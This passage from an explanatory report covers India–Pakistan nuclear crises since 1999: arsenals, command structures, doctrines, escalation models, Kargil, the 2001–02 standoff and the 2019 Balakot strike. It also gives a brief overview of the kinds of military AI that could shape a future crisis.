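# Nuclear crises between India and Pakistan since 1999, and what military AI could change

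## What makes a clash between India and Pakistan a nuclear crisis?

India and Pakistan have both openly possessed nuclear weapons since 1998. They have disputed the mountainous region of Kashmir since 1947, when Britain partitioned its Indian empire into India and Pakistan, a separate state for the subcontinent's Muslims. India regards Kashmir as an integral part of its union, while Pakistan holds that the region's accession to India was unlawful. Each administers part of the region, and a military boundary called the Line of Control separates the two parts. The countries fought wars in 1947–48, 1965 and 1971 without settling the dispute. The 1971 war ended with Pakistan's eastern wing breaking away as Bangladesh.

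Both countries carried out nuclear tests in 1998. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Sood, 2026), written from an Indian standpoint, counts six confrontations since then: the Kargil conflict of 1999 and the militarised crises of 2001–02, 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025. All but Kargil followed an attack that India blamed on militants based in Pakistan. Pakistan denies directing such attacks. Both armed forces are now introducing artificial intelligence to help find and strike targets, which could change how the next confrontation unfolds.

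*How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) takes its definition of a nuclear crisis from a long-running academic database. Two nuclear-armed states are in a nuclear crisis when a disruptive act makes their behaviour more hostile and raises the chance of fighting between them. Neither state has to move a warhead, but the weapons still matter because leaders on both sides must consider them at every step.

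### Arsenals

India had about 190 nuclear warheads and Pakistan about 170 in January 2026, according to estimates in *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook.

| | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 48 Jaguars and Mirage 2000Hs | 36 Mirage IIIs and Vs |
| Land-based missiles | 88 launchers, from Prithvi-II (250–350 km) to Agni-V (over 5,000 km) | 126 launchers, from Nasr (70 km) to Shaheen-II (2,000 km) |
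| Sea-based missiles | K-15 (700 km), on a submarine | None in service; Babur-3 cruise missile in development |
| Warheads in storage for other launchers | About 26 | About 8 |

These are outsiders' estimates, because neither government publishes a count. Analysts work from satellite images, official statements and guesses at how much plutonium and enriched uranium each country has made. In *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) calculate that Pakistan's material could in theory yield 308 to 569 warheads. They settle on 170 partly because Pakistan has too few launchers for several hundred. For India, the Federation of American Scientists, a US research group, also arrived at 190 in 2026, based on enough plutonium for 140 to 225, according to DT Next's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads*. Hans Kristensen contributed to both figures for India,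 so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The readiness of each country's warheads matters as much as their number. Pakistan stores its warheads separately from their launchers. In 2013, a former head of its missile complex said that each warhead was kept in three or four parts, each at a different site, to be assembled only at the last moment. Analysts long assumed that India also kept its warheads and launchers apart. Kristensen and Korda now think, though with considerable uncertainty, that India may occasionally send about 12 warheads to sea on one submarine. India's navy commissioned its third ballistic-missile submarine, INS Aridhaman, on 3 April 2026. Arms Control Association's *India Commissions Third Ballistic Missile Submarine* (2026) describes three submarines as the minimum for round-the-clock patrols, and notes that the government had not officially announced the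 commissioning.

### Who can order nuclear use

In India, civilians decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The Political Council of the Nuclear Command Authority, which the prime minister chairs, authorises their use, and the military's Strategic Forces Command carries out the order, according to IMPRI's *India’s Reported Deployment of 12 Nuclear Warheads*.

Pakistan's prime minister likewise chairs a National Command Authority, whose members include ministers and senior officers. Under it, the Strategic Plans Division handles almost everything else, including war plans, storage, budgets and the movement of nuclear forces. A constitutional amendment in late 2025 changed the top of this structure. It made the army chief, Field Marshal Asim Munir, chief of defence forces as well, and created the post of commander of the National Strategic Command, with nuclear responsibilities.

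Observers disagree about how much this changed. Chatham House's *Pakistan’s 27th constitutional amendment moves it one step closer to authoritarian rule* (2025) says Munir gains full command over the Strategic Plans Division. The Indian outlet The Wire's *How the 27th Amendment Shifts Pakistan Army's Military Control Over Nuclear Weapons* goes further, placing all nuclear authority in his hands. By contrast, an Asia Times article says the highest constitutional authority remains civilian and the prime minister appoints the new commander. But *Pakistan Army*, an account by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA), adds that this commander reports through the army's chain of command. Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the legal right to decide from control over the people who would carry out the decision. The prime minister still chairs the authority, but the officers who hold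 the weapons answer to the army chief, so it is hard to imagine a Pakistani nuclear order that he opposed.

### No first use and full-spectrum deterrence

India's declared policy is no first use. It promises to use nuclear weapons only in response to an attack with weapons of mass destruction, including chemical and biological weapons. The government recently repeated this commitment to Parliament. India also does not distinguish between tactical and strategic nuclear weapons, as Sood explains, so it would treat the use of a small warhead against an Indian tank column like any other nuclear attack.

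Doubts about the pledge come partly from India's growing readiness. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) reported that India appeared to be "pre-mating" some warheads, meaning joining them to their missiles in peacetime. This is weak evidence of a change in policy, because a submarine meant for retaliation has to carry its warheads, and a land-based missile that is ready to fire is more likely to survive a first strike. Still, keeping warheads and missiles apart had imposed a delay on any Indian first strike, and Pakistani planners cannot tell what India intends by looking at a sealed missile canister.

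Pakistan has no policy against using nuclear weapons first, as Khalid Kidwai, a retired general who advises the National Command Authority, said in May 2024. Under its policy of full-spectrum deterrence, Pakistan keeps nuclear options of every range and size to deter conventional as well as nuclear attack. Pakistani planners particularly feared an alleged Indian plan known as Cold Start, under which Indian troops would seize a shallow strip of Pakistani territory before Pakistan or outside powers could react. Kidwai described the expected force as eight or nine brigades, some 32,000 to 36,000 soldiers, moving within two to four days. Pakistan built the short-range Nasr missile in response. Its range is 70 kilometres, so it is of little use except against troops on or near Pakistani soil.

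Pakistan deliberately keeps its nuclear threshold, the point at which it would fire, vague. Kidwai once listed four conditions: India conquers a large part of Pakistan's territory, destroys a large part of its forces, strangles its economy, or stirs up large-scale internal subversion. A shallow incursion of the kind Nasr is meant to stop would not clearly meet any of them. This ambiguity is both useful to Pakistan and dangerous, because an Indian general cannot be sure where the threshold is.

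Since the May 2025 conflict, when India struck Pakistani bases with missiles and Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, critics have questioned whether the policy works. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How the bomb failed to deliver security in Pakistan* (2026) calls its promise "huge but false". Kazmi, a Pakistani brigadier, counters in *Denying Space for War in South Asia* (2026) that Nasr took away India's confidence in limited ground attack. India did not invade in 2025, which fits his claim but does not show that Nasr was the reason. Kazmi also says that Pakistan never described Nasr as a tactical nuclear weapon. But Kristensen and colleagues record Kidwai crediting "tactical nuclear weapons" with blocking serious Indian operations, and a Pakistani foreign secretary acknowledging that Pakistan has them.

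### Missiles that can carry either warhead

India and Pakistan both field dual-capable missiles, which can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. Kristensen and colleagues believe that all of Pakistan's nuclear launchers are dual-capable. The design saves money but creates two problems in wartime. First, the side under attack cannot tell which warhead is coming, and the countries are so close that it has only minutes before the missile lands. Second, an attacker may destroy part of the other side's nuclear force while attacking a launcher or base as an ordinary military target. The second problem arose in May 2025, when India's conventional strikes hit air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda assess as having nuclear missions.

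On 14 August 2025 Pakistan's prime minister, Shehbaz Sharif, announced an Army Rocket Force, modelled on China's. *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026), in the Indian magazine *The Week*, describes the force as a way to make more room for conventional war. According to the Pakistani daily *The Express Tribune* (2026), Pakistan held back its Babur and Shaheen missiles in 2025 because India might have taken them for nuclear attacks, and a conventional force separate from the strategic missiles would remove that worry. Both explanations can be true, because Pakistan would find it easier to decide to fire missiles that were less likely to be mistaken for nuclear ones. But the separation helps only if Indian radar operators can tell the two sets of missiles apart. The Chinese model offers little guidance on this, because China fields the DF-26, which can carry either nuclear or conventional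 warheads.

### Three ways to escalate

Forrest Morgan and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, set out the standard vocabulary for escalation in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008). McClafferty (2026) applies it to South Asia in *Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis*. Escalation happens when a conflict grows in intensity or scope past a line that at least one side thinks important, though the other side may not know the line is there.

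In deliberate escalation, a state knowingly crosses a threshold in the conflict to gain an advantage or to convince its opponent that retaliating would be too damaging. Inadvertent escalation happens when a state acts intentionally but misjudges the effect on the other side. Military exercises, missile deployments, air strikes and computer intrusions meant only for spying can all cause it. India's attack on Nur Khan air base in May 2025 landed near Pakistan's joint military headquarters, and according to Stimson Center's *Five Key Concepts to Understand the India-Pakistan Crisis*, US officials reportedly worried that Pakistan would see the strike as a threat to its nuclear command. Accidental escalation results from a technical fault, a misidentified target or a breakdown in command rather than from an intended act.

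Threats work only against deliberate escalation, because they work by dissuading someone from choosing to escalate. Clearer communication about red lines reduces inadvertent escalation, and reliable equipment and careful procedures reduce accidental escalation.

### Four models of a nuclear crisis

Bell and Macdonald ask two questions about any nuclear crisis. One is whether either side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. A lopsided nuclear balance can create this incentive because the weaker state fears losing its weapons before it can fire them, and the stronger state is tempted to destroy those weapons in a counterforce attack. A strategy built on the threat of first use, such as Pakistan's, can also create it. In either case, leaders must still believe they would gain something by going first.

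The other question is whether leaders can control escalation. Control means that somebody consciously chooses each step, so a crisis could in principle escalate to nuclear war under perfect control. Firm command institutions, red lines that both sides understand and working communication channels make control easier, while conventional operations that affect nuclear forces make it harder. McClafferty's restatement of the model adds warning time to the original list of indicators.

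| Model | Incentive to go first | Control | Likeliest route to nuclear use | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase | Strong | High | A leader chooses it, after conventional steps | Kargil, 1999 |
| Stability-instability | Weak | High | None is likely | Doklam, 2017 (India and China) |
| Brinkmanship | Weak | Low | Events run away from leaders | Cuba, 1962 |
| Firestorm | Strong | Low | Choice or loss of control, perhaps with little warning | A possible US–North Korean crisis |

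This classification is open to dispute. Green, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Contrasting Views on How to Code a Nuclear Crisis*, accept that nuclear crises differ in kind but propose another way of classifying them. The May 2025 conflict is also hard to classify. Pakistan still threatened to use nuclear weapons first, which would seem to make the conflict a staircase crisis like Kargil. But McClafferty interviewed 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former diplomats and officers, and concluded that both sides saw little incentive to use nuclear weapons first and believed they could control the fighting, which fits the stability-instability pattern. The interviews are good evidence of what people believed but much weaker evidence that the two sides really had that control, because the crisis had already ended without disaster when the interviews took place.

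### The stability-instability paradox

If two states are both sure that their nuclear weapons deter each other from starting a nuclear war, each may feel safer starting a smaller conflict. The American scholar Glenn Snyder formulated this idea, known as the stability-instability paradox, during the Cold War.

Each government accuses the other of exploiting the room for conflict below the nuclear threshold. In the Indian account, Sood argues, Pakistan relies on its nuclear arsenal to shield it from retaliation while it tries to change the status quo in Kashmir by force. Pakistani strategists think India is looking for a way to fight a limited war without nuclear consequences, and Pakistan intended the Nasr missile to prevent such a war by lowering the threshold for nuclear use. India's responses have still grown, from raids across the Line of Control in 2016 to an air strike on undisputed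 Pakistani territory in 2019 and much wider attacks in 2025.

Sood is reassured by the record and judges that leaders on both sides have contained escalation rather adeptly. Kristensen and Korda agree that both governments worked to keep the 2025 fighting conventional, but still see a serious danger of rapid, unexpected escalation. The record alone cannot settle how serious that danger is, because each crisis that stayed below the nuclear threshold shows only that the threshold was higher than the level the fighting reached, not how much higher.

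### What "AI" means in this setting

Artificial intelligence in an India–Pakistan crisis includes several kinds of software. Data fusion combines radar, satellite, drone and signals data into one picture. Target recognition picks out objects such as missile launchers in images or sensor readings. Decision-support systems rank threats, propose targets or suggest courses of action to commanders. Autonomous munitions, including loitering munitions that circle an area searching for a target, can carry out part of an attack without a person steering them. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can summarise intelligence and draft plans, but can also produce convincing falsehoods in bulk. None of these systems needs the authority to launch a nuclear weapon. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that AI in nuclear command systems worldwide mostly does support work such as maintenance,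 training and routine monitoring, though secrecy makes that hard to check. If that assumption is right, AI is more likely to affect a nuclear decision indirectly, through the conventional fighting and what leaders believe is happening in it.

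## How did the Kargil war and the 2001–02 standoff end without nuclear use?

In February 1999, nine months after the nuclear tests, Indian Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee travelled by bus to Lahore for a summit with Pakistani Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif. Pakistani soldiers had already begun crossing the Line of Control into the mountains of Kargil, a district of Indian-administered Kashmir.

*From Surprise To Reckoning* (2000), the report of India's official Kargil Review Committee, is the source of much of what outsiders know about the operation. The committee's four members worked from official files, intercepted messages and notebooks that Indian troops took from Pakistani soldiers. They criticised India's own agencies at length, which makes the report more convincing on what India missed than on what Pakistan intended.

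### The occupation of the heights

Small reconnaissance parties went in first, in late January or early February, and set up bases just across the line. Heavy snow held them back in March. Most of the force seems to have entered in late April, and it never went deeper than eight or nine kilometres. From the ridges it threatened the highway from Srinagar to Leh, which carries supplies to Ladakh.

The Pakistani intruders mostly crept through unguarded gaps between Indian winter posts, along a front of 168 kilometres. The Kargil Review Committee found that snow had forced the local Indian brigade out of only one of its 25 winter posts. In Open Magazine's *Kargil and Clinton*, an Indian diplomat repeats a common but different version, in which the Pakistanis moved into posts that Indian troops had left for the winter, as both armies customarily did.

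Many of the forward Pakistani positions held food for only two or three days. The committee inferred that Pakistan's planners expected India to counterattack for a few days before foreign powers imposed a ceasefire that left their men on the heights. The planners apparently meant to reveal the incursion in late May, before the main mountain pass opened and India could bring up troops.

Pakistan said at the time the fighters were Kashmiri militants. In his 2006 memoir, Pervez Musharraf, the army chief in 1999, acknowledged that five army units had supported them (DNA, *Musharaff acknowledges involvement of Pak troops in Kargil*). Sharif later said the army had acted without his knowledge. Musharraf insisted that he had briefed Sharif, and the committee thought it more likely than not that Sharif knew the outline of the plan.

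### Why India did not see it coming

Indian helicopter crews repeatedly flew over the intruding soldiers that winter without noticing them. The soldiers wore camouflage and hid when they heard engines. Vibration made it hard for the crews to observe the ground, and peacetime safety rules kept them high and well back from the Line of Control. The crews were also looking for militants slipping through on foot, so they flew along the valleys and rarely crossed the ridges where the soldiers were.

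The larger failure came earlier, when India's external intelligence agency, the Research and Analysis Wing (RAW), missed changes in the Pakistani forces opposite Kargil. During 1998 and early 1999 Pakistan appears to have added two battalions to the 13 already there and moved two others closer to the line. RAW's list of Pakistani units issued on 1 June 1999, weeks into the fighting, still did not show these changes. Its surveillance aircraft covered the area in October 1998 but not again until May. The committee argued that if India had known about the extra battalions, commanders might have asked for winter flights and accepted the risk of sending patrols through the snow.

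Indian agencies also failed to put together what they did know. In June 1998 the head of the domestic Intelligence Bureau wrote to the prime minister about activity opposite Kargil, but did not send the letter to the chiefs of RAW and military intelligence. The Joint Intelligence Committee, whose job was to combine such reports, had no chairman of its own for 18 months. The army did not tell RAW how heavily it had been shelling the Pakistani side, so RAW could not judge whether new bunkers and ammunition stores meant repairs or preparations for an attack. Outlook's *The Lie Nailed*, drawing on passages the government cut from the published report, counted 45 warnings between May 1998 and April 1999, only a quarter of which reached the joint committee.

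Senior officers believed that a large force could not supply itself on those heights, so they took signs of trouble to mean more shelling and infiltration. Better cameras alone would not have corrected that assumption.

Shepherds who sometimes gathered information for the local brigade finally spotted the intruders on 3 May. Patrols confirmed the sighting on 7 May. Four days later the army counted eight intrusions in one sector, with 160 to 240 men. The government in Delhi did not grasp the full scale until about 24 May.

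### A limited war and a forced withdrawal

India sent thousands of troops to Kargil. On 25 May the cabinet approved air strikes but ordered aircraft to stay on India's side of the Line of Control. The committee credited this restraint with frustrating Pakistan's attempt to present Kargil as the start of a nuclear war. The diplomat writing in Open Magazine, who was then posted in Washington, recalled that American officials warned against crossing the line wherever he went, and that they considered even the bombing on India's side excessive.

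India was also preparing to widen the war. Its navy had massed its two fleets in the north Arabian Sea, and on 12 June CIA analysts reported that key Indian garrisons along the western border were getting ready to switch quickly from defence to attack. The Clinton Library's *Kashmir* (2026) includes their declassified assessment. The analysts thought India might seize Pakistani territory to trade for the Kargil heights, perhaps with little warning. They also judged that both armies needed far more time to prepare for a general war, but could start one by miscalculation before they were ready.

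In early June President Bill Clinton made a Pakistani withdrawal the condition for American help in settling the crisis, according to his deputy secretary of state, Strobe Talbott (2004), in *Back from nuclear brink*. Some governments at first favoured a ceasefire that would have left Pakistan holding the heights, but the Kargil Committee says they turned against it after Indian troops recaptured the peak of Tololing. Vajpayee and Sharif also spoke by telephone at least five times during the war, according to Dawn's *Nawaz, Vajpayee spoke over phone in midst of Kargil war, says book* (2020).

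At the start of July, Sharif asked to see Clinton. Karl Inderfurth, then the senior State Department official for South Asia, told the magazine Outlook that Clinton had warned Sharif there was no point in coming unless he would withdraw. Outlook's article *The General Gets Specific* infers from this that Sharif must have decided to withdraw before the trip. But in a book extract published by ThePrint, Sharif never accepts the condition and says only that he is on his way.

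Clinton and Sharif met on 4 July 1999 at Blair House, the presidential guest house. Clinton had a press statement ready that blamed Pakistan alone for the crisis, and threatened to release it that evening. Sharif gave way, and in the Clinton administration's *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan* (1999), the two leaders agreed that "concrete steps will be taken for the restoration of the line of control". In return, Clinton promised only to take a personal interest in India and Pakistan resuming their talks.

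India and Pakistan then set 16 July as the deadline for the withdrawal, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group. The fighting ended late that month. In the war, 474 Indian soldiers and airmen were killed and 1,109 were wounded. The committee said Pakistan's losses were heavier but gave no figure.

The danger continued in August, when India shot down a Pakistani aircraft. Memos in the Clinton Library's *Pakistan 2000* (2026) show that Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, proposed a letter that month urging Vajpayee to avoid provocation. In October Musharraf overthrew Sharif.

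### Did Pakistan ready nuclear weapons?

The claim that Pakistan prepared its nuclear arsenal for possible deployment during the Kargil war comes mainly from Bruce Riedel, a former CIA analyst on the White House staff who took notes when Clinton met Sharif at Blair House. In an essay that became public in May 2002, Riedel wrote that American intelligence had found "disturbing evidence" of these preparations by 3 July 1999. He advised Clinton to raise the matter only when Sharif's aides were out of the room. When Clinton did so, Sharif "seemed taken aback and said only that India was probably doing the same", according to Rajghatta (2002), a journalist who reported on the essay at length.

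Riedel's wording has varied since. Thirteen years later, in *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*, he called the intelligence "very compelling" and said that the CIA's daily brief of 4 July had described preparations for "deployment and possible use". For the war's twentieth anniversary, he wrote in *How the 1999 Kargil conflict redefined US-India ties* that intelligence officials had told Clinton Pakistan was "flirting with nuclear war". These phrases could describe actions as different as moving empty launchers out of storage and fitting warheads on missiles.

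Musharraf called the story of nuclear preparations preposterous. He wrote in his memoir, quoted by Rediff (2006), that Pakistan's nuclear capability was "not yet operational" in 1999. He had strong reason to deny the story. The Nautilus Institute's *The India-Pakistan Conflict* points out that if the preparations took place, he was the most likely person to have ordered them. But his denial could also be accurate in a narrow sense, because a country can test a nuclear device before it has a reliable warhead for its missiles.

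The declassified CIA papers date from June, so they do not settle the question. But on 8 June a CIA analyst wrote that Pakistan may have concluded from a crisis in 1990 that the United States would step in if it saw clear signs of nuclear weapons being readied. Any movement in July could have been a signal meant to prompt the United States to intervene.

Clinton's staff probably received the report Riedel describes, because Talbott also remembered it and the sense of peril it caused. It is still unknown what Pakistani crews were doing. Both men relied on the same intelligence, so their agreement is evidence of what Washington believed but adds little evidence of what Pakistan was doing. Pakistan's withdrawal can be explained without the report. Before it arrived, Pakistan was already losing ground, had no foreign support for its position and knew Clinton's terms.

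### Would earlier detection have calmed the crisis?

Earlier warning of the infiltration would probably have led to a smaller fight. If India had found the first reconnaissance parties in February, it would have faced small groups far from their supplies. Indian troops could have occupied the gaps before the main force arrived, and Pakistan, which was denying any role, could have withdrawn its men without admitting anything. By May, India had to retake fortified ridges by assault, and each week of casualties put more pressure on Vajpayee, a caretaker prime minister facing an election, to strike elsewhere.

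Discovering the intrusion earlier might not have made the crisis less dangerous. A discovery in February would have coincided with the Lahore summit, and public outrage in India might have been just as great. A clearer picture in early May might also have brought air strikes sooner, since India's northern command was already asking for helicopter gunships on 8 May. Delhi misjudged the problem during the few weeks of delay, but it was not yet choosing between dramatic options.

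Detecting nuclear preparations can be more dangerous than detecting infantry. The CIA analyst who described how Pakistan might try to draw in the Americans added that India could notice the same signs and launch pre-emptive strikes before diplomats could act. Finding infantry early gives a government more options with few drawbacks, but finding missile crews at work may convince it that it has very little time. Surveillance good enough to find infantry early will often detect some nuclear preparations too.

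### The standoff of 2001–02

V.P. Malik, India's army chief during the Kargil war, argued that Pakistan's generals believed they could fight a limited war in Kashmir because their nuclear weapons would prevent a conventional Indian attack, according to the Foreign Policy Association's *Kargil disclosures and the nuclear proliferation debate*. A RAND study of the war's lessons found that Pakistanis afterwards disavowed operations like Kargil but still regarded violence as a legitimate political tool. The next crisis, the 2001–02 standoff, began with an attack by militants rather than a military operation.

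On 13 December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament in Delhi. India blamed Pakistan-based militant groups and the Pakistani state, and demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects and permanently end militancy against India. It then began mobilising nearly 800,000 troops in Operation Parakram.

Yusuf and Zeb (2026) give the fullest recent account of the crisis in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*. Moeed Yusuf was Pakistan's national security adviser from 2019 to 2022, and the study concentrates on Pakistan's behaviour, so its judgements about which side acted responsibly should be read with some caution. Its chronology is detailed and well referenced.

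India's strike corps, the armoured formations meant to lead an invasion, were based deep inside the country and needed about three weeks to reach the border. Pakistan's peacetime garrisons are close to the border, and its army was in position before India's had finished moving.

The danger first peaked in January 2002. India had reportedly planned several thrusts across the Line of Control to seize territory, as well as a large commando raid, which it called off. The US secretary of state, Colin Powell, was in contact with both governments and assured Pakistan that India would not attack. The United States also pressed Musharraf to act against the militants. He banned several groups, which gave India a result it could point to from its mobilisation, and the United States then pressured India to de-escalate.

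India had withdrawn its ambassador and the two armies' operations chiefs were not using their hotline, so most messages between India and Pakistan passed through Washington or the press. Two of the nuclear messages in this period were reassuring. On 1 January the governments exchanged their yearly lists of nuclear sites, as an existing agreement required. Later that month Khalid Kidwai, who then ran Pakistan's nuclear forces, gave visiting Italian scientists his four conditions for nuclear use. Yusuf and Zeb think he chose such extreme conditions to calm fears that Pakistan would use nuclear weapons early. But one of the conditions was economic strangulation, and Pakistan invoked it within months, after an Indian minister suggested scrapping the treaty that guarantees Pakistan most of its river water.

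The second peak followed a 14 May attack on a bus and an army camp at Kaluchak, near Jammu, that killed 31 people, including soldiers' families. Indian troops had been at the border for months, so India needed less preparation to attack. Pakistan tested three nuclear-capable missiles in four days in late May. When it received intelligence in early June that an Indian attack was coming, its commanders told their troops to counterattack immediately after the first violation of the border, according to *Islamabads Nuclear Posture its Premises* (2019). Under these orders, a raid that India meant to keep small could have started a much larger battle before either government had discussed it.

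Musharraf sounded calmer than his officials, saying on 2 June that no sane person could even think of nuclear war. That month the US deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, obtained Musharraf's promise to stop militants crossing the Line of Control and took it to Delhi. Tension fell, and in October, after both countries had stayed mobilised for ten months without fighting a war, India announced a "strategic relocation" of its troops.

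Yusuf and Zeb found no public evidence that Pakistan began preparing nuclear weapons for use in this crisis, though they acknowledge unconfirmed reports of missile movements and unusual activity near nuclear sites in May. According to the Daily Times' *Kargil revisited*, Musharraf later disclosed that he had considered using nuclear weapons in 2002 and that only fear of Indian retaliation stopped him. Both accounts may be true, since he could have considered nuclear use without preparing for it. Still, his recollection is hard to reconcile with his public assurances at the time.

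Musharraf wrote that "the Indians blinked", and credited the outcome to Pakistan's conventional and nuclear strength. India could point to the bans on militant groups, although it did not get the permanent end to militancy that it had demanded. *The Indo-Pakistani Nuclear Confrontation* (Joeck 2008) gives the United States an important part in preventing escalation in both 1999 and 2002. Washington had unusual leverage the second time. It badly wanted to avoid a war next door to Afghanistan, where it was fighting with the help of Pakistani air bases and supply routes, and India was reluctant to damage its relations with the Americans. All these influences favored restraint, and nobody has shown that any one of them was decisive. But diplomacy could work only because there was time for it, and in the first weeks there was time largely because India's army was slow.

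### Cold Start and the Nasr

Many Indian officers blamed the mobilisation's failure on its slowness. By the time the strike corps were ready, Pakistan had its defences in place and the Americans were pressing for restraint. A force that large also looked like the beginning of an invasion, so moving it might have crossed Pakistan's nuclear threshold.

In 2004 the Indian army set out its alternative, Cold Start. Smaller groups combining tanks, infantry and artillery would wait near the border and attack at several points within days of an order. They would take land that India could bargain with, but stop well short of endangering Pakistan's survival. The plan depended on the army being able to move this fast and on Pakistan recognising the attack as limited while it was happening.

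In September 2019 the Stimson Center, a US research institute, brought together more than two dozen American, British, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani specialists. In one exercise, teams playing Indian and Pakistani planners estimated what each government would do after a major militant attack. Both teams doubted that India could mobilise within 72 hours and effectively carry out Cold Start, its plan for a rapid, limited offensive. In a scenario where India did so anyway, seizing significant territory and badly damaging Pakistan's forces, the Pakistan team was confident that Pakistan would use a nuclear weapon. The India team considered its offensive limited and expected Pakistan to look for a way out of the conflict.

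The exercise is evidence of what specialists expected, not of what governments would do. But the India team relied on a limit that the Pakistan team did not see.

Pakistan first tested its short-range Nasr missile in 2011, before it was clear whether India could carry out Cold Start. Until then, Pakistan's threat to use nuclear weapons against a small incursion was hard to believe, because carrying it out would have meant striking Indian cities over a few kilometres of desert and inviting the destruction of its own. A small battlefield weapon was meant to make the threat more plausible. Cold Start was probably not the only reason for the change. Arms Control Wonk (2015), a blog by arms-control specialists, also connected full-spectrum deterrence to India's civil nuclear agreement with the United States, which left India able to make more material for bombs.

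The Nasr's short range keeps it near the front, where Indian forces can find and attack it. Participants in the Stimson workshop warned that such weapons make a pre-emptive strike more likely and complicate command. When the exercise had Pakistan move battlefield nuclear weapons forward without firing them, the India team thought it plausible that India would attack them with conventional weapons. Pakistan's commanders would then have to decide whether to fire the missiles or risk losing them, possibly within the first days of a war.

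## What happened in the 2019 crisis after the Pulwama bombing?

In November 2008, ten gunmen from Lashkar-e-Taiba, a militant group based in Pakistan, killed 166 people in Mumbai. India chose not to strike Pakistan and instead gave it evidence against the planners. Ajay Bisaria, India's high commissioner (ambassador) in Islamabad in 2019, writes in *Pulwama* that Indian diplomats were still complaining ten years later that the case had not progressed. This chapter of his memoir describes the 2019 crisis from inside the Indian government.

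Narendra Modi, who became prime minister in 2014, and his national security adviser, Ajit Doval, wanted to escape the constraints nuclear weapons had placed on India, according to Carnegie Endowment (2019). They also rejected the idea that Indian forces must never cross the Line of Control. In September 2016 militants killed 19 soldiers at an army base in Uri, about ten kilometres from the line. Indian troops crossed it, raided what India called militant launch pads and returned. The Stimson Center's *Three Years After Balakot* recounts that India announced the raid publicly and said the operation was over. Pakistan's army denied that the raid had taken place, which also meant it had nothing to retaliate for.

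### From the bombing to the air strike

On 14 February 2019, a suicide bomber attacked a convoy of buses carrying paramilitary police near Pulwama, in Indian-administered Kashmir, killing 40 of them. Jaish-e-Mohammed, a militant group whose leader lived in Pakistan, claimed the attack in a video and said a young Kashmiri had carried it out. India held Pakistan responsible. Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said the attack was of "indigenous origin", arguing that the explosives and vehicle were local and the site was miles from the Line of Control (*Statement by the Spokesperson, Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Pakistan*, 2019). Prime Minister Imran Khan promised to act if India supplied usable intelligence about any Pakistani involved.

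Bisaria flew to Delhi, where security experts told him that the bombing had probably been bigger than planned and had surprised even Pakistan's agencies. Investigators later concluded that Jaish-e-Mohammed had planned it carefully but had not expected it to succeed so well. India was therefore planning a reprisal while its specialists were unsure how much Pakistan's generals had known.

India retaliated twelve days after the bombing. In the meantime, it withdrew Pakistan's trade privileges, put a 200 percent duty on Pakistani goods and lobbied foreign governments. Bisaria told ministers that diplomacy could achieve little more. The army chief, Bipin Rawat, privately told Bisaria that the military response would be much bigger than in 2016, and Bisaria kept this from the diplomats planning the rest of the campaign. Modi faced a general election in April and May. Pakistan was expecting a reprisal,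 and on 22 February its military spokesman, Major General Asif Ghafoor, declared that Pakistan would "dominate the escalation ladder".

In the early hours of 26 February, 12 Indian Mirage 2000 jets reportedly attacked a hilltop site near the Pakistani town of Balakot. The site was in Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province outside the Kashmir dispute. India had not bombed Pakistan since the 1971 war.

In its *Statement by Foreign Secretary on 26 February 2019* (2019), India's Ministry of External Affairs described the country's strike narrowly, as a "non-military preemptive action" against a Jaish-e-Mohammed camp that was training suicide attackers, on a site chosen to spare civilians. The ministry also said that the strike had killed "a very large number" of militants, although India was still awaiting further details. An official told reporters that day that about 300 had died, and the president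 of Modi's party later said more than 250.

Ghafoor had already announced on Twitter that Indian aircraft had crossed the Line of Control and gone back. At a press conference quoted by ISAS (2019), a Singapore research institute, he said the jets had "jettisoned their payload" on uninhabited ground when Pakistani aircraft challenged them.

### What did the Balakot bombs hit?

Outside researchers located the impact sites within two days. DFRLab, the open-source investigations unit of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, judged in *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation?* (2019) that the strike had probably failed. Reuters then obtained a commercial satellite image from 4 March that showed details as small as 72 centimetres across. According to the Reuters report in Onmanorama's *Balakot madrassa still intact, only pine trees hit* (2019), at least six buildings were standing and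 the site looked almost the same as it had in April 2018. Reuters journalists visited the area twice and found no sign of a destroyed camp or of deaths. Villagers showed them four craters and some splintered pines.

Indian officers explained the intact buildings by saying that the air force had used a version of the SPICE 2000, an Israeli guided bomb, that carried less explosive and could pass through a roof before detonating. Such a bomb would kill the people inside but leave only a small hole. Air force sources told ThePrint that five of these bombs had landed within two metres of their aim points. ThePrint also published satellite images showing four dark spots on the roofs, possibly patched holes, and noted that tents visible before the strike had disappeared. Indian officials said they had radar images proving the hits, but did not release them at the time.

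The timing counts against the patched-roof theory. *India's strike on Balakot*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defence institute, examined a sharper satellite image from the day after the strike and found the roofs undamaged. Pakistan would have had to repair them almost at once. The analysts also thought that even a bomb with less explosive would leave damage visible from space.

The Strategist's analysts identified three impact sites and noticed that all three bombs had missed by similar distances in nearly the same direction. A SPICE 2000 normally lands within about three metres of its aim point, so the pattern suggested a mistake in the coordinates. One possible cause was a mix-up between two ways of measuring height. Satellite navigation measures height from a smooth mathematical model of the Earth, while many maps measure it from mean sea level, and around Balakot the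 two differ by about 33 metres. If the Indian planners had confused them, each bomb would have flown accurately to a point about 33 metres above its building. Because glide bombs descend at a slant, it would then have passed over the roof and hit the slope beyond. The analysts acknowledged that another error in the data could have had the same effect.

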